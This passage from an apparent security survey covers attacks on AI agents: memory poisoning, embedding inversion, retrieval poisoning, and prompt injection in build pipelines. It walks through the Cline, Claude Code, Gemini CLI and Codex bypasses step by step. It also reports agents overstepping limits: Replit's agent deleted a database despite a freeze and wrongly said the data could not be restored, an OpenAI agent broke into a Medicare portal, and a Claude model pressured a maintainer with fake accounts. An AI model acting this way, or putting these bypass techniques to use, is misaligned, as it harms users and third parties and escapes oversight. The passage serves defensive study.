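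The agents chose the risky tool in 97–100% of trials. In another set of trials, the planted memory made them run steps in an unsafe order 53–69% of the time, such as making a transfer before the required audit. Neither failure occurred when the memory was empty or held only harmless entries. One planted entry among 100 harmless ones still worked in at least 92% of trials.

These agents had instructions to put stored preferences above default guidelines, which seems to make the attack easier. Without that instruction, the attack's success rate fell only to 94% for two of the models and stayed at 100% for the third. However, two of the three are among their makers' lighter models, and a larger model might resist the attack better.

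### Recovering text from stored embeddings

Document stores can also leak. A company may guard its embeddings less carefully than the documents behind them, because an embedding is a list of numbers that looks unreadable. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding. Their method repeatedly embeds the guess, compares the result with the target and corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, as well as patients' full names from clinical notes. Longer passages were harder to recover word for word.

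This method needs access to the embedding model that produced the embeddings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, weakened that requirement by training a system to translate embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one, without any text that both models had embedded. From the translated embeddings, they could recover topics and personal details, though not the exact wording. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret is therefore weak protection. A stolen set of embeddings should count as a leak of the documents, and anyone who deletes a confidential document should delete its embedding too.

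### Controlling who can write

The simplest defence against planted text is to limit who can add to the store. This works if the authorised writers are honest and nobody takes over their accounts, which can be true of a handbook that three people maintain. It doesn't work for a store that takes in web pages, customer tickets or email, because such a store is meant to collect text from strangers.

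Such a store can still record provenance (who supplied each text and when), so that after an attack, staff can find and remove everything from the same source. Provenance can't establish that a statement is true, and its reliability depends on how well identities are checked, because an attacker with 50 accounts looks like 50 sources.

### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system designed to limit the influence of planted text that gets retrieved. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups, often of one passage each, and has the model answer from each group separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. One method of combining the answers extracts keywords from all of them, counts each keyword once per answer, and gives the model only the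 frequent ones for its final reply.

The guarantee is easiest to see with a multiple-choice question and a simple vote. Suppose the retriever returns *k* passages and the attacker controls at most *k′* of them. Count the votes from the *k* − *k′* honest passages that are sure to remain. If the leading answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the attacker can't change the result when

$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

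If one of ten passages is planted, nine genuine votes remain. Suppose five are for 30 days, three are for 14 days because their passages are out of date, and one gives no answer. The planted passage can narrow the count to five to four at most, so 30 days still wins whatever that passage contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With two planted passages, a two-vote lead is no longer enough.

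With no attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of one set of questions about recent news, about the same as an ordinary system. It could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38%. Xiang and colleagues mostly tested attacks that planted one of ten retrieved passages. Zhang and colleagues tested RobustRAG against PoisonedRAG, whose texts made up nearly all of the five retrieved passages. The attack still succeeded 31% of the time, down from 62%. The guarantee didn't apply there because it requires clean passages containing the answer to outnumber planted ones.

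The method needs many more model calls, and it works poorly when an answer depends on several documents. If a supplier's email names the ship and a separate schedule gives its arrival date, neither passage alone answers the question. Larger groups of passages help, but they leave fewer votes.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) also criticise RobustRAG for losing information when it reduces answers to keywords. Their system answers from each document separately, checks which answers contradict each other, and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers agree. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. They prove that planted documents are very unlikely to survive when the attacker controls at most a fifth of a large set and the contradiction checker makes few errors.

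They designed this for web search, where reaching the top of the results is hard. In a store that ranks by similarity alone, a text that repeats the question goes to the top, so preferring high-ranked texts would favour the attacker.

Checking provenance could make these guarantees more useful. If the retriever accepted only one passage per verified source, an attacker with one account could fill only one of the ten places. However, the retriever would also lose good passages whenever one department had written most of the relevant documents.

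### Filtering planted texts

Other defences try to recognise planted texts before the model reads them. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that many published results depend on a giveaway in the test material, since PoisonedRAG's texts begin with the exact question. When they deleted only the question, the retriever still found 93% of the texts, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%.

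TrustRAG, which looks for suspicious clusters of similar texts and then resolves conflicts among the rest, did best in Zhang and colleagues' tests, cutting PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5%. But its clustering step, which had caught every planted medical text, missed 83% of them after Kumar and Sahaym padded them with shuffled words. Nie and colleagues tuned their planted texts for chunking and reranking, and 69% of their attacks on GPT-4o succeeded despite TrustRAG.

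These filters rely on planted texts continuing to look like the ones in the tests. They can also discard legitimate documents, and 12 of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed don't report how often this happens at the setting used.

### Reviewing and separating memories

Checking memories before an agent saves them has the same difficulty. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag queries claiming that one patient's data was under another's name. It caught 261 of 270 attack queries on the medical agent but none on the other two agents, where the false explanations were about products and exam questions. A general request to flag anything risky caught some attacks on all three agents, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries in one hospital dataset.

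Giving each user a separate memory would stop MINJA as Dong and colleagues tested it. They object that an attacker could take over the victim's account, but that is much harder than asking a shared assistant questions. Separation would also prevent the agent from using what it learns from one user's tasks to help another, and it doesn't help if the agent saves an instruction from a web page or email that the user asked it to read.

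Xu and colleagues tried summarising each conversation before saving it. This cut attack success to 61–64% because the summary often left out the planted rule, but every rule that survived still worked. They also stored developers' rules separately from users' preferences and told the agent that the developers' rules always take priority. Attack success then ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on the model and the software around it. This defence depends on the model obeying the ranking, but the agent often followed the planted entry even with both entries in its context.

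Telling the agent it had made a mistake didn't help either. In every trial it used the risky tool again on a later task, because the planted entry was still in memory. Users therefore need to be able to see and delete what an agent has saved, and the harness has to block any tool that must never run, since a stored preference can't override a block there.

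## Coding agents that read strangers' text inside build pipelines

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test a program, package it and publish new versions. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, a job can start when someone files a bug report or proposes a change, or at a fixed time each night. Each job runs on a temporary computer called a runner, which often holds secrets such as cloud service passwords and the tokens that let a project publish releases under its own name.

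These jobs used to follow fixed steps. Many projects now also run a coding agent that reads each new bug report (an "issue" on GitHub) or proposed change, then labels it, replies or edits the code. On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can write that text. EchoLeak took effect only when an employee asked Copilot a question, but filing an issue can be enough to start a pipeline agent, and nobody is there to approve its tool calls.

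Microsoft (2026) found people already trying this on public projects. One hid instructions in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but the model reads in the raw text. Another disguised an attack as a request for "diagnostic telemetry" and gave the agent step-by-step instructions for adding code to a documentation page to steal visitors' login sessions. The agent made the edit and proposed it as a change. The target was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft thinks the attacker was testing what would work.

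### How an issue title could lead to a Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a job that used Claude to triage, or sort, every new issue. Any GitHub user could start the job, and Claude could run any shell command on the runner. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) and *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, describe what this made possible.

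1. The job pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and told Claude to install a helper package before going on.
2. Claude installed the package. npm, the usual installer for JavaScript packages, can run a package's own setup script during installation, so Khan's code ran before the model had any chance to inspect it. This worked every time he tried it on a copy of Cline's project.
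3. The attacker's code could then reach the build cache, a store of downloaded packages that saves later jobs from fetching them again. Nobody can overwrite an entry in this cache. But since November 2025, GitHub has deleted the least recently used entries as soon as a project's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker can fill it with junk, wait for the real entries to disappear, and save poisoned ones under the same names.
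4. Cline's nightly release job loaded its packages from this cache at about 2 a.m. UTC. It would pick up the poisoned entries and run the attacker's code.
5. The release job held the publishing tokens, which the code could now steal. Cline used one npm package for both its nightly and its regular command-line releases, so the nightly token could publish either.

The triage job had few rights. Its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues, and its only other secret was the key for using Claude. Willison (2026) explains in *6th March 2026* that the two jobs were linked because both stored their packages under the same cache key. Claude was a confused deputy here, though the authority that mattered most belonged to a different job.

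Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up by email and with a message to Cline's chief executive, got no useful answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The page Cline used to check its work didn't list the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens.

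The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had Cline's npm credentials and that the credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The release differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., just under eight hours after the compromised one. Cline found no stolen user data and no unauthorised releases of its editor extensions, which most of its users have. The attacker could have used the same token to publish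 a program that stole passwords.

Rizwan gives no download count. The figure in the title of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* may exceed the number of people affected. If it comes from npm's download counter, it also includes build servers and repeat downloads.

How the attacker got in is also less certain than that title suggests. Khan showed that the issue title worked on his copy of the project. On Cline's real project, he found that the nightly job had failed several times between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of a cache-poisoning tool he had published, so someone had probably poisoned the cache before he went public. He calls the triage job the most obvious way in but did not find the issue that started it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also describes only what the attacker "reportedly" did.

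RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found that Anthropic's official example of a triage job, which many projects had copied, used the same setting as Cline to let anyone start the agent. Anthropic did warn in its documentation that the setting was risky, and advised using it only with very limited permissions, such as permission to label issues.

RyotaK objects that even this permission gives an attacker too much, because someone who steals a token that can edit issues can wait for a trusted developer to ask Claude for help, then change the developer's text before Claude reads it. Claude would then follow the attacker's instructions in a job with far greater permissions. He reported this on 17 January, a month before the Cline release, and Anthropic now makes the agent ignore any issue that someone edits after the job starts.

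### Hostile instructions inside the product: Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker added code to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, using a GitHub token that had too many rights and that Amazon had exposed through its build configuration. The code, which Amazon shipped in version 1.84.0, contained a prompt meant to make the assistant delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon reported in its security bulletin that a syntax error had kept the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems.

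Injected text probably gave an attacker access to Cline's release process, and the tampered release contained an ordinary install script. At Amazon, the attacker got into the release process by ordinary means and put the injected text in the release itself. A filter on issues and web pages would not have protected Amazon's users, because the instructions came with a product they had chosen to install. Those users depended on Amazon to review its code changes and limit the permissions of its access tokens.

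### Meged's attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex

Cline had chosen a dangerous setting. In 2026 Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, tested whether coding agents were safe in the configurations their makers chose. He attacked the public projects of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI so that any weakness he found couldn't be blamed on an inexperienced customer.

He told Help Net Security, in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism". He thought the flaws were in how the harness combined decisions that were each reasonable. One part of the harness approves a command because it only reads a file, and another part publishes the output of approved commands by default. If the file contains a secret, the harness publishes it.

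**Claude Code.** Meged broke Anthropic's GitHub version, Claude Code Action, three times in about three months, each time after a fix. Arent, in *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describes all three rounds from Meged's talk at the Black Hat security conference:

- *A harmless-looking option.* The harness let Claude run certain commands of the version-control program Git and used 23 checks to catch shell tricks in them. One option of an approved command names a program for Git to run. The checks found nothing suspicious in the text, and Git ran the program. Anthropic responded by removing most shell access.
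- *Two lists that didn't match.* Claude Code approved more than 40 read-only commands without asking. A second list confined such commands to the project's folder, but it was shorter, and a command that prints a file's lines in reverse order was missing from it. Claude could therefore use that command to read the runner's secrets. A reporting feature then published them in the public summary of the job. Anthropic closed this output.
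- *A download counter.* Claude's page-fetching tool could open about 98 well-known sites without permission, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish models and see how often people download them. Meged created 64 model pages, one for each possible character, and had Claude spell out the secret one page at a time, as in ZombieAgent. The public counters showed him which pages it had fetched, so he needed no server of his own.

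Anthropic fixed the download-counter leak in version 2.1.163 and rated its severity as medium (6.0). OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists the leak as *CVE-2026-54316* (2026).

In pipelines, Google's **Gemini CLI** approved every tool call automatically because nobody was present to approve them. Google recommended also giving the agent a short list of permitted commands when it reads strangers' text. But in automatic mode the tool ignored the details of that list, so permitting one harmless command permitted any command, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). Google also tried to keep secrets from the agent by starting it with a copy of the settings that had the secrets removed. But the program that started the agent kept the original settings, and the agent could read them from that program because both were on the same runner.

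The flaw has the maximum severity score, 10.0. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how the company's researchers used the broken list and a leaked credentials file to go from a public issue to editing rights over one of Google's cloud projects.

OpenAI used Codex in two phases to find duplicate issues. The first phase, which had no access to the GitHub token, read a stranger's issue and classified it. An ordinary program checked the classification, and a second phase, which had the token, applied the label. But the two phases shared a folder, and Codex treats a file called AGENTS.md in that folder as instructions. Meged got the first phase to write that file. The classification passed the check, and the second phase followed Meged's instructions.

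### How far the argument holds

The Codex case best supports Meged's argument. Checking the classification and loading the project's instructions were both sensible, but nobody checked whether the first phase had written those instructions. The Gemini case supports the argument less well, because a harness that ignores its operator's list has an ordinary bug, whatever its other parts do.

"Just the delivery mechanism" also understates the model's part. Every attack needed the model to follow a stranger's instructions, which is sometimes hard to achieve. In a separate test, Microsoft researchers stole a key from Claude Code Action. They expected Claude to refuse to print anything that looked like a key, so they called the task a compliance review and told Claude to leave off the first seven characters. Leaving those off also got the key past GitHub's scanner, which looks for the usual format.

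Microsoft's test otherwise fits Meged's pattern. Anthropic ran shell commands in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) with the secrets removed, but the file-reading tool ran outside it. Anthropic blocked the route six days after Microsoft's report. Tenable's *TRA-2026-27* describes a related flaw, since fixed, in which a settings file in a proposed change made Claude Code Action start a tool server without approval. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws, four of them unfixed at the time, that let a project's own Git settings run commands through seven coding agents.

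Meged proposes that the harness check again whenever it uses a result, instead of relying on a label such as "read-only" from an earlier stage. This would have caught AGENTS.md if the second phase had checked who wrote the file. The rule is hard to follow, though, because the developer has to find every place where one part of the system relies on another part's checks. RyotaK alone has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system.

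Google responded by changing Gemini CLI to enforce the list and to ignore a folder's settings until the operator marks the folder as trusted, although it knew this would break some customers' pipelines. OpenAI split its workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only and protected AGENTS.md. Anthropic first told Meged that its threat model did not cover reading files outside the project, because it had never meant the list as a security barrier. It added that it would be interested in a way to steal data, and it then paid bounties and closed each route he found.

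Meged stresses that Anthropic's fixes weren't lazy and that the company treated him well. He objects to paying for each bypass separately because it lets a company consider a problem closed when the next bypass will come from the same design. The three rounds in three months support his argument. According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), the vendors have now fixed all the flaws Meged reported. But customers have their own copies of these workflows, and Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public projects (SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*).

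### Which defences would have stopped the Cline attack

The table assumes that the attacker followed the path Khan described.

| Defence | What Cline had | What the defence would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No secrets in jobs that read strangers' text | Publishing tokens kept out of the triage job | Theft of the Claude key only |
| Separate jobs for reading and publishing | Separate jobs with a shared cache | The move into the release job, if the caches had been separate too |
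| Read-only token for the agent | Read access to code, write access to issues | Nothing, because any job could write to the cache |
| Sandbox with network limits | Any command, with internet access | Installing the package or poisoning the cache, depending on the limits |
| Approval of exact commands only | Any shell command | Installing the package |
| Short-lived publishing tokens | A long-lived npm token | Use of the stolen token on 17 February |

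Cline had largely followed the two most common pieces of advice, which are to keep secrets away from the agent and to separate triage from release. Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", which forbids Willison's lethal trifecta in any one workflow and treats an agent's ability to change things as seriously as its ability to send data out. A developer who applied this rule only to Cline's triage job could have removed the Claude key and still missed the publishing tokens in the next job.

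Separating the jobs therefore means separating everything they share. The shared resource was a cache at Cline and a folder at OpenAI. Cline has stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials, which adds only a few minutes to each release. This would have stopped the attack even if the attacker had full control of the triage job.

A read-only token still helps because it stops an agent from directly changing the code or other people's issues. But a job that publishes software needs permission to publish. Cline now gives that job a short-lived credential instead of a permanent token. GitHub confirms the identity of each run, and npm accepts the release on that basis. A thief can't steal this credential and use it a week later. This protection matters beyond Cline, since attackers also used stolen release credentials against the AI gateway LiteLLM in 2026.

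It doesn't protect a release job that is already running the attacker's code, because that code could publish during the run. RyotaK showed a similar weakness in Claude Code Action. He got Claude to reveal the credentials a job uses to prove its identity, which an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the project.

A sandbox could have kept the attacker's script away from the cache. Limiting which sites the runner may contact would have helped less than it seems, because Khan's package came from GitHub, which a triage agent has to reach.

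GitHub's Copilot agent had the same problem, despite filtered settings, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan got past all three. The agent read the secrets from a parent program, encoded them so that the scanner didn't recognise them, and sent them out in an ordinary code upload, which the firewall had to allow. Network limits make theft harder, but keeping secrets off the runner is more reliable, because an agent that posts its work on a public site always has a way to send data out.

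Nobody is present in a pipeline to approve commands, so the developer has to list in advance the exact commands an agent may run. A triage agent needs only a few, such as reading an issue, searching for similar ones and adding a label. Such a list would have stopped the Cline attack when Claude tried to install the package, and it would hardly limit the agent's work because sorting issues never requires installing software.

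The list of approved commands has to cover each command's arguments as well as its name. Meged's first attack used an approved Git command with an unexpected option. RyotaK found that even the command for viewing an issue would accept a web address, and Claude could put a secret in that address. Anthropic now runs that command through a small script that accepts only a single issue number. The Gemini flaw shows that operators should also test whether the harness enforces the list.

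Exact approval is less convenient for a developer at a keyboard, who is asked again for each small variation of a command. Claude Code offers to remember the answer, and if the developer accepts, it saves the whole command in a file, including any password. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of such files (Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*). Developers can avoid this by keeping passwords out of commands.

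Cline removed its triage agents and plans to give any future automation read-only access and no shell. It also now tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working. That test would have prevented the 17 February release, although the thief probably already had a working token when Cline began replacing its tokens on 9 February.

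## Agents that do damage with no attacker involved

An agent can delete a database or break into a website even when nobody has planted text for it to read. OWASP's list for agents covers such cases under tool misuse, in which an agent uses its legitimate access to do something nobody intended. They count as security failures partly because they look much the same to the victim as an intrusion, with missing data or unexplained commands in a server's log. The defences also overlap. Denying an agent's account permission to delete files blocks deletions prompted by an attacker as well as those caused by the model's own mistake.

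*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares the problem to an employee who misuses their access. It covers models that government agencies use, and defines a misaligned model as one whose goals, and therefore behaviour, differ from what its developers or users intended. Such a model can pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider, but agencies haven't yet adapted their insider-risk programmes to it. Agents have both damaged their own users' systems and broken into strangers' systems, and the comparison fits the first case better.

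### The Replit database deletion

Replit is a service whose AI agent writes programs from descriptions in ordinary English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application. Tom's Hardware reports that by the eighth day he was complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", though he still liked the agent's writing and its response to his ideas.

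On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted a company's production database, the live database that holds its real data. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), had told the agent not to change any code without permission. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model. The agent could still reach the database, and no control outside the model stopped the deletion.

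The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo it. He tried a rollback anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in a blog post on AI failures. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than the first reports suggested. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes.

Why the agent deleted the database is still unclear. When Lemkin questioned it, it called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part", a phrase Nolan (2025) quoted in the headline of *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. Other headlines described the agent as "panicking". Such statements are weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates them in response to a question and may have no accurate information about what led to its earlier output. This agent had also just been wrong about the rollback.

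The public account of Lemkin's case rests mainly on his posts and the agent's replies. Logs would be better evidence, because a full log could have shown whether the freeze instruction was still in the context window when the agent ran the command. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system-related factors such as training data, contextual ones such as a prompt injection, and cognitive ones such as a misunderstood request. It recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools for investigators.

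People also disagree about whose fault it was. Lemkin asked how anyone could use Replit in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit had sold him a service that made it easy to give an experimental agent access to live data, though one could argue that he shouldn't have done so. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, said the deletion should never have been possible, and began introducing automatic separation of development and production databases, a safeguard that works even if the agent ignores every instruction.

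Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was just trying it out. In July 2026 several developers said that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and whole databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). That entry is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so it is good evidence that people complained, but not of how often deletions happen.

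### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had internet access, and much of the information it needed was on public websites.

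Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal run by the agency Services Australia, where researchers look up aggregate statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

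After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a flaw that made the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface, with no account or password. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence". In an email to Services Australia, OpenAI said the model had used the flaw to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file on the server.

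This fits only a broad definition of tool misuse, because the agent used the internet connection OpenAI had given it to gain access that neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had granted. Replit's agent, by contrast, already had the access it needed to do harm.

The direct harm was small. The portal held no individual claims or personal details and was separate from the systems that hold them. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Most of the anger was about how long the government took to find out.

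| Date in 2026 (eastern Australia) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for reporting security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
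| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

OpenAI didn't notice the breach for almost eight weeks. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and found the breach. It took 29 more days to tell Services Australia, and the news took another nine days to reach the office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. Albanese called the delay and OpenAI's use of a public mailbox to report the breach unacceptable. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it.

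OpenAI's account of what the agent accessed has changed. In an email of 10 September, it said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By the end of the month, it said the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It has consistently said it found no access to patient records.

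Marles said at first that the agent's visits to three other government websites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to "Australian government websites", in the plural. The failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare also suggests that Marles's assessment was premature. As of late September, the government hadn't decided whether OpenAI had broken any law.

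According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". They were accidental in that nobody at OpenAI wanted them, but the agent had to find and use a flaw to get in. If that took little skill, other agents could probably do it too.

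Kwon also said the delay occurred because OpenAI's staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident. It has also tightened network restrictions and monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use. Services Australia's minister asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected one.

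### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

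The institute then replayed variations of the scenario. In some, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and this didn't lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the institute asked about such an attack separately, the model's answers often described it as harmful. A model's answers about harm are therefore a poor predictor of what it will do during a task.

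Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that they have improved or that they behave better when they treat a situation as a test. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Because the safeguards were off, the test doesn't show how often a customer's agent would do this. It resembles the Replit case in that Lemkin's freeze and the institute's statement about a real person were both text in the context window, and neither prevented the act.

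### Least privilege for agents

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database. The quickest way to set this up is to let the agent use an employee's login, which can probably also change prices, email customers and delete the database. Under least privilege, the agent would have only the access it needs to remove duplicates, so it could do none of those other things.

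**A separate identity**, with its own account, lets the company give the agent fewer rights than the employee has, see in the logs which of them made a change, and shut the agent out without locking out the employee. This is difficult to set up for agents that act on someone's behalf. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) explains that common login standards, such as OAuth 2.0, assume a predictable program and a single authenticated party, either a person or a fixed machine identity. An agent is less predictable, and it may pass parts of the job to other agents.

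With **narrow, short-lived credentials**, the account's key might allow changes to only one table for one hour. An expiry time would have mattered most at Cline, where the thief used a stolen token days later. It helps much less against an agent's own mistakes, since an agent can delete a database in seconds, so narrow scope is what limits the damage in those cases. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them straight afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

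One safeguard is to keep test and production systems separate. The agent works on a copy of the database, someone checks the result, and a different program applies the approved changes to the real database. If the agent deletes the copy, the company can make another. The credentials must be separate too, because an agent on the test system can still reach production if it can find a production password. The copy also needs protection if it contains real customers' details.

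The company can make an agent's deletions reversible by having the database mark entries as deleted and keep them for 30 days, and by storing backups where the agent's account can't reach them. Lemkin's experience suggests that people should also be able to find and use the restore function without asking the agent about it. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or exposing a private file to a stranger.

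These measures protect the systems of whoever runs the agent, so they would have done little for Services Australia. OpenAI's agent needed only an internet connection, not a password, and the damage was on someone else's server. A sandbox that allowed only approved websites might not have helped either, because an agent researching medical spending has good reason to visit a public portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI could have prevented the breach by giving the model saved copies of web pages instead of a live connection, but a model trained this way gets less practice with the working websites it will later have to use.

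### Human approval, and why people stop reading the prompts

Some necessary actions are hard to reverse, such as sending a payment or permanently deleting old records. The usual advice is to make the agent wait for a person's approval before taking them. The harness has to enforce the wait. Lemkin had required this kind of approval, but only through instructions to the model, which could still run the command without it.

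People get tired of approving requests. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and makes one dangerous request in a month of 20 working days. Its user sees 4,000 prompts that month. At ten seconds each, reading them takes 33 minutes a day, and the user soon gets used to approving every one. If the harness asks only about actions that the company can't undo, and there are four of those a day, the user sees 80 prompts in the month, and the dangerous one is much easier to notice.

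The Frontier Model Forum recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also worries that approval prompts may create an "illusion of oversight" if people ignore them or click through, but it treats this as an open question and gives no figures on how often it happens. The problem gets worse when many agents work in parallel and affect each other's work, since nobody can review every output. A company could measure how often its staff click through by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they should refuse and counting how many approve it.

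Approval also depends on the reviewer understanding the request. A request to delete the production database is easy to refuse, but the agent at the Medicare portal would have asked to send one more query to a public statistics site, and a tired reviewer might well have agreed. No staff could approve each step in billions of training runs, so the limits for work on that scale have to be in the software and the network. Later sections describe CaMeL, a design in which code checks each action against a policy.

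### How the Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. It published its brief in June 2026, a few weeks after the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies issued the guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The brief is mainly about attacks, but the Forum says measures against them may also prevent accidental harm.

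In this division of responsibility, developers, the companies that build the models, should anticipate how people will use a model, assess the general risks, and keep working on defences against prompt injection, poisoned memory and unsafe tool use. Deployers, who offer agents to users, should supply the firmer controls: sandboxes, least privilege, checks on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and logs where appropriate. Responsibility is split this way because a model's behaviour is hard to predict, whereas a deployer can set fixed limits on what the agent can reach.

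Users also play a part, because an agent can do more damage when they grant it more permissions. The brief gives separate roles to the companies that supply tools and harnesses, and to the websites that agents visit, which may be able to detect what an agent is authorized to do.

The division of responsibility fits the Replit case fairly well. Replit was the deployer and controlled the database connection, so separating test from production was its job, while Lemkin decided to trust the agent with real data. The division also gives model makers, who are the Forum's members, a smaller share of the firm controls than it gives their customers.

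The Medicare breach fits the brief less well, because the brief is about agents deployed for ordinary use. This agent was still in training, and OpenAI was both its developer and its operator, with no outside user. Services Australia ran the website that the agent visited. It had never agreed to take part and didn't detect the breach. It was responsible for fixing the flaw in its portal, but only OpenAI knew that an agent had used the flaw. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, which would give the owner of a breached website a right to be told.

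## Third-party tools and skills: MCP servers and the ClawHub marketplace

Strangers write many of the tools that agents use. When a user adds a tool, the agent receives a written description and code. The harness puts the description, which explains what the tool does and when to call it, in the model's context window. The code runs when the model calls the tool, often on the user's computer and with the user's access to files and accounts.

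A tool's description or its code can be harmful. A harmful description has an effect only if the model follows it, so the model's training can offer some protection. Harmful code can run whenever the model makes an ordinary call to the tool.

### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

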